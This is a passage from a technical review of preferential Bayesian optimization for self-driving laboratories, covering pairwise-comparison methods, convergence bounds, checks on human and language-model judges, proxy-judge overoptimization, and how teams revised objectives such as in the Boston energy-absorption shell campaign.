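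*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, which chooses the first recipe by calculating how well it would do against every other possible recipe. Astudillo and colleagues consider this calculation impractical with even a moderate number of settings. The simpler version with two draws appears in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026). It treats both recipes alike, whereas many other methods always compare a new recipe with the current favourite. This difference could matter if a judge tends to favour whatever is new.

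A campaign that relies on comparisons needs a way to choose the winner at the end, because it has no measured scores to rank the samples by. The recipe with the highest predicted utility may be one that nobody has made, so a careful team would make it and compare it with the best existing sample before reporting it. Lin and colleagues instead show the scientist all the results at the end and let the scientist choose.

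### When samples cost more than opinions

Much of this research counts only the judge's answers, as if samples were free. That suits animation design, where a computer renders both options in seconds. In a laboratory, making two new samples for every question can use up the budget very quickly. Erarslan and colleagues therefore count two costs, one for producing a sample and one for judging a pair, and compare three ways of working:

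- Make two new samples for each comparison.
- Make one new sample and compare it with the previous one.
- Make one new sample and compare it with several earlier ones.

Suppose a sample takes an hour to make, a comparison takes two minutes, and the team has ten hours. If the team makes two new samples for each comparison, it gets 8 samples and 4 comparisons. Comparing each new sample with the previous one gives 9 samples and 8 comparisons. If the judge compares each new sample with up to five earlier ones, the team gets 9 samples and 30 comparisons in exactly ten hours.

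The group's simulations followed this logic. Making two new samples each time worked best when only the judge's time was expensive, although making one worked almost as well. When production and judging cost about the same, comparing each new sample with the previous one worked best. When production cost far more than judging, making several comparisons per sample clearly helped, and making two new samples each time was by far the worst option. Production probably costs far more than judging in most self-driving laboratories, so the judge should normally compare each new sample with several old ones.

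This works only if the old samples are still fit to judge. Erarslan and colleagues developed their method for products such as extruded food, which people have to assess while it is warm, so each sample can be compared only with the one before it. Spectra and images don't change, so repeated comparisons are easy in microscopy. If there is time for only one comparison per sample, the software can keep track of the best sample so far and have each new sample compared with it, as in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026). N samples then yield N − 1 comparisons.

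These costs also affect whether comparisons are worth using. Lazzaro and colleagues simulated a search through 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, using recorded hydrogen yields to generate the judge's answers. Measuring the yield gave much better results than asking the same number of comparison questions. On a fixed budget, comparisons did better only when a measurement cost several times as much as an answer. The test ran for up to 800 comparisons, so each catalyst appeared about 25 times on average, far more often than a real judge would put up with.

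### Separating what a sample is from what it is worth

The methods so far use one model that goes straight from recipe to utility. If instruments already measure the properties that the scientist cares about, and the difficulty is only how to weigh them against each other, two models work better. The design of Lin and colleagues looks for the recipe x that maximizes

u(y(x)),

where y(x) is the list of properties that recipe x produces, such as strength, weight and cost, and u is the scientist's utility for such a list. The campaign alternates between experiments and questions:

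1. The laboratory makes a batch of samples and measures their properties.
2. A Gaussian process learns to predict the properties from the recipe.
3. The software shows the scientist pairs of property lists, and the scientist picks the better one in each pair.
4. A second Gaussian process learns the scientist's utility from these choices.
5. The software uses both models to choose the next batch, allowing for the uncertainty in each.

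The lists in step 3 can describe samples that don't exist yet, so the scientist can answer many questions in one sitting without waiting for experiments. But the lists could also describe materials that are impossible to make. To avoid this, the software draws a random but plausible version of the property model and includes only results that this version could produce. In simulations, searching a wider range of property values led to too many questions about results that no recipe could reach.

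Lin and colleagues also tested how often the scientist has to be available. In one set of simulations, a judge who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time answered 25 questions after each of three batches. In another, the judge answered all 75 after the first batch and none later. For the methods that used EUBO, the two schedules gave final results that were not statistically different. A single-model method with Thompson sampling did much better when the questions were spread over the three batches. At the fusion physicists' pace, 75 questions would take about 45 minutes.

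The two-stage design is especially useful when the scientist's preferences change. Suppose a team has made 60 alloys and then decides that low weight matters more than it had thought. The property model remains valid because it uses only recipes and measurements. The team discards the old comparisons, answers a new set of questions and refits the utility model, without making any new samples. In a single-model campaign, the old comparisons are the only data and all reflect the old preference, so the team would have to compare the samples again.

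This protection has limits. The software chose the 60 alloys to suit the old preference, so few of them may be in the region that now looks best, and the property model's predictions will be less certain there. If the new preference concerns a property that nobody measured, such as corrosion resistance, the team has to measure it before either model can help. The design also can't handle a judgement that depends on something missing from the list, such as a surface that looks wrong to an experienced researcher.

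In *Coactive Preference-Guided Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Shao, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) have the user pick the better of two results and then describe a third that would be better than both. Each round yields three comparisons, because the suggestion also counts as better than each of the original two. Another model learns to predict what the user will suggest, and the software uses this prediction when it chooses the next pair.

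In a case study on adjusting a plasma treatment for a patient, this method did better than one that used only pairwise choices. The treatment had to be quick, avoid overheating the skin and keep heat away from the surrounding area, goals that a user can easily put into numbers. A microscopist might find it harder to describe a better spectrum. Users may also suggest results that no recipe can achieve. Such suggestions are still evidence of their preferences, but they don't help the laboratory make a sample.

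### Several hidden objectives

Sometimes the judge can't combine everything into one preference. If one coating looks smoother but another has a better colour, the judge may give a different answer each day when asked which is better overall. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2025) ask for a separate choice on each quality. The judge, or several judges with different interests, might choose the first coating for smoothness and the second for colour.

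The software fits one Gaussian process to each quality. The aim is to find the Pareto-optimal candidates, those that no other candidate matches on every quality and beats on at least one. To choose a pair, the software draws random weights for the qualities and then uses Thompson sampling on a combined utility. Leaving out a small correction term, this is the lowest of the weighted utilities:

min(θ₁u₁, θ₂u₂, …).

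Suppose one coating has utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, another has 0.5 and 0.5, and both weights are 0.5. The weighted sum is higher for the first coating, at 0.55 against 0.50. Taking each coating's smaller weighted utility instead gives 0.10 and 0.25, which ranks the second coating higher. Other weights favour other compromises, and since the weights change in every round, the search covers the whole range of trade-offs.

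Astudillo, Li and colleagues found that this method did best overall in six simulated problems. Methods adapted from searches with measured objectives gave mixed results, and a standard method that asked for a single overall preference did consistently worse. But this method requires a separate answer for each quality every time a pair is compared. The campaign also ends with a set of good compromises, and somebody still has to choose among them.

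### What the convergence results promise

Several groups have proved that preferential Bayesian optimization eventually finds the best recipe or comes close to it. Many of these proofs bound the regret, which is the total shortfall over T comparisons, as the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues does for measured scores. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Γ is the most information that T comparisons could provide about the utility, and it grows slowly when the utility is very smooth.

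| Method | How it chooses a pair | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The most promising new recipe against the previous one | (ΓT)^(3/4) |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | The peaks of two random utility functions | Γ√T |
| Kayal and colleagues | The most uncertain pair among the recipes still in the running | √(ΓT) |

Xu and colleagues gave the first such bound for preferential Bayesian optimization over a continuous range of recipes. If we treat Γ as constant, their bound on the average shortfall falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of T, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The other two bounds fall with the square root, so halving them takes 4 times as many. These are worst-case limits, and a method with a weaker bound may still do well in practice. Xu and colleagues' method had the lowest average error on six of their seven test functions after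 30 steps. But Erarslan and colleagues object that it needs some direct measurements of the utility to set its parameters, which a campaign based only on comparisons can't supply.

The strongest bound comes from *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025). It shows that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal recipe is of the same order as the number of measured scores needed, even though a comparison carries much less information. The two numbers can still differ by a large constant factor, and in the catalyst simulations measured scores did much better than the same number of comparisons.

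At the end of each round, their method drops recipes that are very unlikely to be the best, so the remaining comparisons are between closer rivals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing a lopsided pair reveals little because the answer is almost certain in advance. Estimating a utility gap of 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero. But very close pairs are the most tiring for a real judge and the most likely to produce "can't tell".

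Other results cover campaigns that choose from a finite list of recipes. Astudillo and colleagues proved that when EUBO chooses pairs of recipes to compare, the expected shortfall of the recommended recipe falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes conditions such as a minimum difference in utility between any two recipes. Astudillo, Li and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling eventually identifies the best recipe, but did not establish how quickly.

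All three bounds in the table assume that the utility is smooth in a way that matches a known kernel and that the judge's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model. A judge who gets tired, or who favours whichever sample is on the left, breaks the second assumption. The bounds also assume that the utility never changes, which is the most important assumption for a long campaign. Regret measures the distance from one best recipe, but a different recipe may become the best if the judge's taste shifts.

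A change of taste also distorts the fitted utility. Suppose a beats b in ten early comparisons, the judge changes their mind, and b beats a in the next ten. Each has ten wins, so the best-fitting gap in utility is zero. The model now implies, with fairly little uncertainty, that the judge is indifferent between a and b, although the judge had a clear preference the whole time. More answers correct this only slowly, because the model gives old and new answers equal weight.

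The same gap between theory and practice appears when advice comes from a language model. The method in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) shifts the surrogate model towards regions that a language model prefers, and these preferences change as results come in. The regret bound covers only a simplified version with a single preference fixed at the start. In that version, a preference that matches the true objective tightens the bound, and a mistaken one does not change the rate of convergence.

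## Campaigns steered by scientists' judgements, and how to check the judge

In most tests of preferential methods, the judge is a program that looks up a known score and never changes its criteria. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Capture Human Preference* that only a few studies have tried these methods with a person giving the answers. In those studies, the quality of the result depends on the person as much as on the algorithm.

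### Printing vases and cones

Deneault, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Bayesian optimization improves the efficiency of printing objects with subjective qualities*, let one member of their team steer two 3D printers by text message. One round went like this:

1. The software chose three designs and the printer made them.
2. A camera photographed the prints, and a program sent the three pictures to the team member's phone.
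3. The team member replied with a ranking.
4. The software updated its Gaussian process with the ranking and chose the next three designs.

The first printer drew the outline of a vase on glass with thinned latex caulk. The software controlled six dimensions of the outline, including the radii of the rim and base. The judge favoured slender vases in three campaigns and bulbous ones in three others. These dimensions have no effect on print quality, so the judge could have rated drawings on a screen just as well. The group used the vases mainly to check that the whole system worked.

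The second printer made pairs of plastic cones at 300 millimetres per second, a demanding speed for a shape prone to blobs, strings and gaps. The judge wanted smooth, accurately shaped cones. This time the six settings did affect quality. They included the nozzle temperature, the flow of plastic into the outer wall and the length of filament that the printer pulls back between moves.

The group wanted speed as well as quality, but the judge saw only photographs, so the software could have earned better rankings by making the printer slower. With a low enough acceleration, for example, the print head would never have reached its set speed. The group therefore let the software adjust only settings with little or no effect on print time. The prints took 222 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 23 seconds.

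| Target | Campaigns | When progress levelled off | Campaigns that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slender vase | 3 of 79 rounds | Around round 30 | 1 |
| Bulbous vase | 3 of 79 rounds | Around round 16 | None |
| Pair of cones | 3 of 100 rounds | Near the best settings by round 15 in two campaigns | 1 |

The bulbous campaigns levelled off sooner even though the group had deliberately started them with slender vases. The researchers suspect that the two weaker campaigns spent too long exploring regions the judge disliked.

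The best evidence for the method is the pictures of the final designs. The vases mostly look slender or bulbous as intended, and the cones are well formed. The progress curves are weaker evidence because they plot a utility that the group estimated from the same rankings that steered the search. Within a single campaign, the curve always ends at its maximum, because its last point is the design with the highest utility under the final model. This would happen even if the judge ranked designs at random. To compare campaigns, the group fitted one utility to the pooled rankings and so identified the two weaker campaigns, but those rankings still came from one person.

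The comparison with random search is also weak, because the group ran only one random campaign for slender vases and one for cones. Both did worse than the steered campaigns, by a wide margin for cones and a smaller one for vases. Deneault and colleagues warn that a single random campaign may be unusually lucky or unlucky, and they rely instead on their simulations. According to the paper's supplement, the simulated judge perceived each sample's utility with a random error of 5% of the full range. A judge that careful would pick the better of two samples 98% of the time if they differed by 15% of the range.

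A more convincing test would have a second person compare the final cones with cones from hand-tuned settings, without knowing which were which. Anyone who repeats the study should also check the code, because the paper and its supplement describe the algorithm differently. In the main text, each set of three includes the option the model currently ranks highest, but in the supplement, the chosen version of the algorithm leaves that option out.

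### Asking the judge to beat the result

Erarslan and colleagues included a test of this kind in their food-extrusion campaigns. Three operators with different levels of experience each looked for good settings to make a plant-based meat substitute. The software recommended a temperature, a water feed rate and a screw speed, and the operator compared each new product with the previous one. The first 15 of the 30 settings followed a fixed plan.

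At the end, the operators made the recipe that the model rated highest, then tried to improve on it by any means they liked. They made between one and four attempts each, and none preferred their own version. Because the software had no part in choosing these last samples, they are better evidence than a rising utility curve. The researchers warn that their flattening curves don't prove the search had found the best possible recipe. But the operators knew which sample was the software's, and a few attempts cover very little of the range of settings.

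De Witte and colleagues asked whether their expert could have written a formula instead. Their robot pushes a block across a table to a target, and the software tunes four settings of its controller. The expert's formula added up the time taken, the squared distance from the target and the abruptness of sideways movements, with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. The expert's choices between real pushes then showed that accuracy and gentleness mattered more than speed. The group changed the weights to 0.035, 7.5 and 11 so that the expert's favourite pushes would also score best. Relative to time, accuracy now counted about 21 times as much as before and gentleness about 31 times.

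The new formula's results still differed from the expert's judgements in many comparisons. It did well on the best tenth of the pushes and worse on the rest. Part of the problem was that no term penalised late corrections, so one slow push with a large correction at the end got a fairly good score.

The group then fitted a Gaussian process to all the expert's comparisons and used it as a fixed objective for ordinary Bayesian optimization. The resulting settings scored better on this objective than those from the original campaigns, but the comparison favours the new search because only that search had the objective available to optimize. The expert also watched the new pushes on the real robot and agreed with the model's ratings, which is more persuasive evidence, although the check was informal.

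### Voting for a target spectrum

In 2023, Biswas and colleagues tested their system, which builds a target pattern by vote, on ferroelectric films. A voltage can reverse the electrical polarisation of these films. At each spot, the microscope raised and lowered a voltage and recorded the film's response as a loop. The team wanted to find symmetrical loops.

The scientist votes 0 (bad), 1 (good) or 2 (very good) on each spectrum. The first one with a vote above 0 becomes the target, and later ones are blended into it by the formula

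T_new = [(1 − p)V·T_old + p·v·S] / [(1 − p)V + p·v].

Here S is the new spectrum, v is its vote, V is the sum of the earlier votes, and p is how strongly the scientist wants the new features, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first spectrum gets a vote of 1, the second gets a 2, and p is 0.5, the second spectrum makes up two-thirds of the target. If a third spectrum then gets a 1 with the same p, it makes up only a quarter, so the target becomes harder to change as votes accumulate.

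During the voting, a spectrum's score is its similarity to the target plus a bonus for its vote. When the scientist is satisfied with the target, the program fixes it, drops the bonus and recomputes all the earlier scores from the stored spectra, which takes little computation. It then runs without the scientist. The designers made this switch irreversible so that the program wouldn't keep interrupting the scientist, but this means a scientist who later sees a better spectrum can't change the target.

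In a live run, the system measured 110 spots on a film in under 30 minutes, whereas measuring every point would have taken 15 to 24 hours. Any method that measured only 110 spots would save most of that time. The target also did little to separate good spots from bad ones, because the system predicted high scores for nearly the whole area. Blending may contribute to such problems. The team wanted symmetry, but the program scored loops by their similarity to one averaged loop, so a perfectly symmetrical loop of a different size could lose points.

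### Letting a model vote between checks

Because new patterns can appear late, the same group introduced a method in 2026 that keeps the scientist involved throughout. Biswas and colleagues call it proxy-modelled Bayesian optimization. It uses a stand-in judge, a model that answers in the scientist's place:

1. The microscope records a new spectrum, and the program finds the earlier spectrum that looks most like it.
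2. The program lends the earlier spectrum's utility to the new one and uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict three votes, one against the current best and two against randomly chosen spectra.
3. After every five or ten spectra, the scientist looks at all the unchecked votes and types in the numbers of the wrong ones.
4. The program reverses those votes and recalculates every utility.

The group tested the method on simulated images and on recorded measurements of two areas of a lead titanate film, but not yet on a live microscope. On the film data, the scientist corrected an average of 16% to 25% of the votes, depending on the area and the interval between checks. If the scientist caught every mistake, the stand-in was right at least 75% of the time. The search ended at spectra similar to those it found when a person cast all the votes. In both areas, the researchers judged the chosen spectra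 less noisy than the spectrum with the largest loop area, which a conventional formula would have picked, though the difference was slight in one area.

The program that votes in the scientist's place is reported to reduce human voting by at least 75%. This overstates the saving, because the scientist still has to look at every vote to find the wrong ones. The number of interruptions does fall, from 50 in a campaign to 10 or 5. The scientist also sees the program's answer before giving an opinion, which makes it easy to let a doubtful vote stand. A lab could measure this effect by hiding the predicted answer for some of the pairs.

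Corrections were common at the start, usually fell below 10–20%, and then jumped when the microscope found spectra with new features. This is partly because the model assigns a new spectrum the utility of an earlier one. No earlier spectrum has a higher utility than the current best, so the model can never give a new spectrum better than even odds of beating the current best. The model can recognise more of what the scientist already likes, but it relies on the scientist to identify improvements.

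### How to check a judge

All these campaigns treat the scientist's answers as the standard, so the scientist's consistency needs measuring. The simplest way is to ask some questions twice. Choung, Vianello and colleagues did this in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023) with chemists at the drug company Novartis, who chose which of two molecules they would rather pursue. In each of two trial rounds, every chemist answered 200 different questions and 20 repeats, with the repeats in random order and position.

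The group reported the results as kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. *Rating experiments in forestry* gives the formula as

κ = (p₀ − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With two options chosen equally often, p_e is 0.5. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers had an average kappa of about 0.6 in both rounds, which corresponds to the same answer 80% of the time. Agreement between chemists was lower, at 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, or about 70% and 66%. The paper also lists raw self-agreement for each chemist, from 79% to 100%. These percentages are higher than the kappas imply, so a team planning its own campaign should probably use the more cautious figure.

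Self-agreement also gives a rough estimate of accuracy. If a judge picks the truly preferred sample with probability q, two independent answers to the same question agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 80% implies that q is about 89%. The estimate assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, and it detects only random mistakes, not a fixed bias such as a preference for shiny samples.

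Twenty repeats are enough to identify a judge who is guessing, but not to measure consistency precisely. If a judge's true consistency is 80%, the measured rate can easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. Swapping the two samples' positions in the repeats also reveals any preference for one side of the screen. The chemists showed no clear preference, choosing a given side between 47% and 57% of the time.

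Circular preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a, are another warning sign. To test for them, the judge compares each pair at a separate time, so that the earlier answers are not fresh in mind. A judge who is right with probability q on each pair gives a circular result with probability q(1 − q), which is 25% for someone guessing and 10% for someone who is right 89% of the time. The rankings in the printing study could not reveal circular preferences within a set of three. If the same circle recurs, the judge may be weighing smoothness in one pair and shape in another rather than making a mistake, in which case separate questions about each quality would work better.

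Drift in a judge's taste is harder to identify because samples become more alike as a search closes in on good settings, which makes the judge's answers less consistent even if their taste hasn't changed. The remedy is to store some pairs from the first few rounds and show them again throughout the campaign. If the judge repeats those answers after an hour but not after a week, their taste has probably shifted. De Witte and colleagues looked for such a shift by checking which terms of the formula their expert seemed to follow in each round. They found no clear pattern, but they had only about nine answers per round.

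The same stored pairs can reveal fatigue if the judge sees some at the start of each session and some at the end. This matters in slow campaigns. Printing 300 pairs of cones takes more than 18 hours even without the base layers, and Deneault and colleagues say a campaign could last over 40 hours, with the printer waiting for an answer after every third print.

A second judge can review the stored pictures after the campaign, without seeing the first judge's answers. If each judge is self-consistent but the two disagree, collecting more answers won't resolve the disagreement, and the team has to decide whose preference the campaign should follow. In their main study, Choung and colleagues instead treated all 35 chemists as one judge, which gives an average taste that may not match any individual chemist's.

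A judge is easier to check when an instrument measures the goal and the judge only advises. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) treats an expert's comparisons as noisy evidence about the measured score. The software compares the information expected from another question with that expected from another experiment, accounting for the cost of each. If the answers are noisy or expensive, it relies on measurements alone and performs like ordinary Bayesian optimization.

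### How well a model can imitate a judge

After their campaigns, Deneault and colleagues trained a model to predict the judge's choices from the photographs. One neural network reduced each picture to eight numbers, and a second used those numbers to predict which of two prints the judge would prefer. The group trained the second network on about 1,000 choices from four vase campaigns and tested it on about 500 from the other two. It correctly predicted 82.5% of the choices between slender vases and 87.9% of those between bulbous ones. For the cones, the group trained on two campaigns and tested on the third, where 82% of the predictions were correct.

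These results are good, but the best possible score is unknown without repeated questions. If the judge was as consistent as the Novartis chemists, even a perfect model of the judge's true preferences would match only about 89% of the answers. The averages also include many easy pairs from early rounds, whereas the prints compared near the goal of a search are almost the same.

The chemists were much harder to imitate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Choung and colleagues' model scored about 0.60 after 1,000 answers and about 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still improving. The chemists' question was deliberately vague and 35 people answered it, whereas a slender vase is a simple target for one person.

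Where a lab can reuse a model depends on the model's input. The printing model takes photographs as input, so in principle it could rate cones from a different printer or a different plastic. De Witte and colleagues' learned score depends only on the controller settings, so if somebody puts a heavier block on the table, the same settings will get the same score, however badly the robot now pushes the block.

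### Language models as judges

A trained stand-in needs hundreds of human answers before it is useful, but a language model can answer from the first round and doesn't get tired. Recent work suggests that language models can approximate group opinion, although the tests are mostly on text. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model chose the better of two written arguments and matched the majority choice of human raters 72% of the time, while two individual raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This comparison favours the model, because a majority vote averages out individual differences. A fairer test compared the model and each rater in turn against the remaining raters. The model did at least as well 84% of the time, but the raters agreed so little that there was not much shared preference to match.

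Language models need the same checks as people. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model to compare each pair of options twice, with the order swapped, and keeps only the answers that stay the same. It collects about 30 judgements per option and converts them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Asking directly for a score from 0 to 5 is about 30 times cheaper, but the model's use of the scale is more likely to drift. Discarding inconsistent answers also loses information, because an answer that changes with the order may mean that the two options are about equally good. A method that accepts "can't tell" as an answer could use that information.

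Adding language models' judgements to human ones may bring only a modest gain. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), a method that used both was 1.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting new human choices than one that used human answers alone (uncertainty range 0.3 to 2.5). A small gain may still be worthwhile if human answers are expensive.

A lab can test a language model on pairs that its own scientists have already judged. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* does this with 1,000 of the Novartis pairs. Two of those chemists agreed only about two-thirds of the time, so a language model that matched 70% of the answers would agree with a typical chemist about as often as another chemist does.

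Language models can also help while a person remains the judge. In *LILO* (2025), people comment in ordinary language, a language model converts their comments into preferences between samples, and a Gaussian process learns from those preferences. The language model may misinterpret a comment, so the person should see some of the resulting comparisons.

In *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization*, the language model only advises on where to search. It gives each region it suggests a confidence score from 0 to 1, and this score sets how far the surrogate model's predictions shift. In a laboratory search for battery electrolytes, the method reached 90% of the best observed value within 6 rounds, while the alternatives needed more than 10. In a separate test on recorded chromatography data, random regions with the same size and confidence slowed the search, so the content of the advice mattered.

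### How a search exploits a stand-in judge

Once a model replaces the judge, its predictions become a new objective, and the search will find candidates that the model overrates. This happens even if the errors are random. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the model's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.5 units of utility. The candidate with the highest prediction will look about 1.25 units better than it is. With 10,000 such candidates, the top one will look about 1.9 units better than it is. A longer search therefore makes the problem worse. A model that is correct on 82% of ordinary pairs may still be badly wrong about the sample with the highest prediction.

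Choung and colleagues saw this when they used their learned score to guide a program that generates molecules. Once the program pushed the score beyond the range in the training data, it began to produce odd and even chemically invalid structures. They had to limit the optimization or stop it near the edge of that range.

The cone model also has a likely loophole. The judge wanted smooth surfaces, but the group shrank the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels before training, which lost some of the detail about smoothness. A printer steered by that model could produce rough cones that look fine at low resolution. Deneault and colleagues suggest that such a model could replace the judge and make the loop fully automatic, but they measured its accuracy on prints from a search steered by a person's rankings. They don't show how it would rate prints from a search that was trying to maximize the model's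 score.

The scientist's checks should therefore concentrate on the samples with the highest predicted utility and those least like any seen before. A few random pairs are still needed to estimate the average error rate. At the end, a person who hasn't seen the model's scores should compare the winner with the best sample that a person has already judged.

Corrections also change the score. When the scientist reverses a vote in the method of Biswas and colleagues, the program recalculates the utility of every earlier spectrum, and a different one may score highest. If the scientist was fixing a prediction error, the goal is the same and the score now represents it better. If the scientist has come to prefer a new kind of spectrum, the correction revises the objective. The record of reversed votes looks the same in both cases.

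## Campaigns whose objective people rewrote after early results

A written scoring formula changes only when someone edits the script, whereas a human judge's preferences can drift unnoticed. People usually edit the formula because the results disappointed them, but other problems can also produce poor results. A better formula won't help if the robot arm is crushing the samples, so a team needs to know whether the formula caused the poor results before rewriting it.

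### Five reasons and their signs

| Reason for a change | Typical sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A loophole | The score rises while something else that matters gets worse, or the top samples look wrong | The objective, by adding what it leaves out |
| A score with too little information | Samples that failed for different reasons get the same score | The objective, by recording more about each sample |
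| A faulty measurement | Repeats disagree, or two quality checks contradict each other | The instrument or the procedure |
| An unattainable target | The best results sit at a limit that nobody can move | The target, or the materials |
| A new scientific interest | The score works, but people have noticed something it ignores | The objective, or the plan for the next campaign |

Snapp and Brown advise operators to watch four plots while a campaign runs. They use one of these, the "performance gamut", to check the metric. It plots every sample's score against a second property, which should be related to the score but not directly tied to it. In a search for tough materials, the second property could be stiffness, which separates flexible samples from stiff ones with the same toughness.

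A loophole can show up in this plot as a steady drift in the second property. Suppose a campaign scores coatings for scratch resistance and also records their thickness. If each new record-holder is thicker than the last, the software may be raising the score just by adding material. The plot shows this only if someone recorded thickness, so operators should also look at the raw data and physical samples behind the top few scores. When a score carries too little information, the poor samples may instead be scattered across the whole range of the second property, because they are poor for different reasons.

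The parity plot compares predicted scores with measured ones. If the points form a shapeless cloud, the surrogate model has learned little, and the cause could be the model, noisy measurements or a score that lumps different failures together. Repeating a few experiments helps to separate these causes, because close agreement between repeats rules out noise. If the points follow the diagonal but flatten at the top, the model is underestimating the best samples. Snapp and Brown's remedy is to refit the model to data from near those samples, without changing the objective.

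The proximity plot shows each sample's score against its distance from the latest experiment. When samples that are close neighbours in the model have very different scores, Snapp and Brown recommend reconsidering the model. An intermittent fault, such as a nozzle that sometimes clogs, would produce the same pattern, so it makes sense to check the equipment first. In *Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy*, Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023) note that when microscope software measures only one part of an image, the cause is often an instrument effect such as tilt.

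Response scatter plots show the score against one setting at a time. If the best samples lie at the edge of a setting's range, the operator should widen the range, but sometimes that is impossible. In one of Snapp and Brown's plots, the best results lie at the end of the range of a material property, and no available plastic extends that range. They take extending it as a goal for materials development. For a team with a fixed target, it may also mean that the target can't be reached with the available materials.

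The four plots are unlikely to reveal a new scientific interest, because the score leaves out whatever has caught the scientists' attention. Someone usually notices it in images or spectra. Since the old score still measures what it was meant to measure, the team can also finish the campaign and pursue the new question in another one.

### The Boston energy-absorption campaign

The most extensive public record of a campaign whose objective changed comes from Boston University. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory that prints hollow plastic shells and crushes them to find shapes that protect what is behind them by absorbing energy, as a car's crumple zone does. Five 3D printers, a robot arm, a scale, a camera and a testing press made and tested about 50 shells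 a day. The software chose among seven plastics and set 11 shape parameters. The campaign included 25,387 experiments, 13,250 of which gave valid data.

The score was based on energy-absorbing efficiency. Every protected object has a stress it can tolerate, called the threshold stress σ_t. An ideal cushion would push back with exactly that stress until it was completely flat. The efficiency K is the energy that a real shell absorbs before it exceeds the threshold, as a fraction of this ideal:

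K(σ_t) = (1/σ_t) ∫ σ dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_t.

Here σ is the stress, ε is the fraction by which the shell has been shortened, and ε_t is the value of ε at which the stress first passes the threshold.

Until experiment 4,829, according to the paper, the software chose experiments by their efficiency at one fixed threshold. The researchers then noticed that a shell could have a low efficiency for several different reasons. An invented example with a threshold of 1 megapascal (MPa) shows the problem:

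- Shell A pushes back with a steady 0.2 MPa until it has lost 70% of its height, and then the stress shoots up. Its efficiency is 0.2 × 0.7 / 1, or 14%.
- Shell B reaches 1 MPa almost at once, buckles, and then carries 0.2 MPa until it has lost 70% of its height. Ignoring the brief peak, its efficiency is also 14%.

Shell A would cushion a more delicate object very well, with an efficiency of 70% at a threshold of 0.2 MPa. Thicker walls or a stiffer plastic might produce the same behaviour at 1 MPa. Shell B is poor at every threshold and needs a different shape. The software received only the figure of 14% for each shell, so it could not distinguish between them.

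The researchers therefore began to track two numbers for each shell: its maximum efficiency over all thresholds and the stress at which that maximum occurs. In the example, A becomes 70% at 0.2 MPa and B 14% at 1 MPa. The press already recorded the whole force-displacement curve, so they needed no new measurements. After the change, the best maximum efficiency in the campaign rose rapidly from 45% to 55%.

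This revision fixed a score that did not distinguish between different kinds of poor result. It did not close a loophole, because bad shells had not been earning high scores. The oxide-film researchers had a more extreme version of the scoring problem, since their failed films gave no electrical data.

Nobody kept a second search running on the old score, so the new score's contribution to the ten-point rise is unknown. Snapp and colleagues say they did not set out to measure acceleration. Both figures are maximum efficiencies, so the rise isn't an artefact of comparing two formulas. But the old score counted only efficiency at one particular stress, even if a shell did very well at another. Part of the rise may have come simply from rewarding maximum efficiency directly.

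The goal also changed, from finding the best cushion for a given load to finding the best cushion without fixing the load. The old goal might be the right one for a company padding one particular product.

The paper's main text mentions one change of score, but there were more. The supplement to an earlier version, *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2023), lists the rules that the software used to choose experiments, in the order the team added them. The first few used five different measures of performance:

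| Measure of performance | Valid experiments |
|---|---|
| Energy absorbed over the whole test | 24 |
| Energy absorbed per unit of mass | 1,691 |
| Acceleration in a simulated impact | 93 |
| Efficiency at a target stress | 249 |
| Maximum efficiency, with a penalty for peaking far from a target stress | 97 |

The fourth measure was efficiency at a fixed threshold, and the software used the second measure for far more of these experiments. The fifth scored shells on their maximum efficiency but still gave higher scores to those that peaked near a chosen stress. Many later rules were designed to find shells with high efficiency across a range of stresses.

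*Discovering tough and impact-resistant structures using a self-driving lab* (Snapp, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same project, explains the problems with using absorbed energy as a score. Once a shell has been crushed into a solid lump, pressing harder keeps adding to the energy it absorbs, so the total has no upper limit and depends on how hard the press can push. In this laboratory the test stopped at 4,500 newtons, or when the plates were less than 0.4 millimetres apart. Energy absorbed per unit of mass or volume also tended to be higher for denser shells and stronger plastics.

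Raw energy absorption is a flawed objective because a dense, strong block can absorb plenty of energy while passing on enough force to wreck whatever it should protect. A long search for raw energy absorption would probably have found such a design. Snapp gives this problem as a reason for preferring efficiency but does not describe a search that ran into it.

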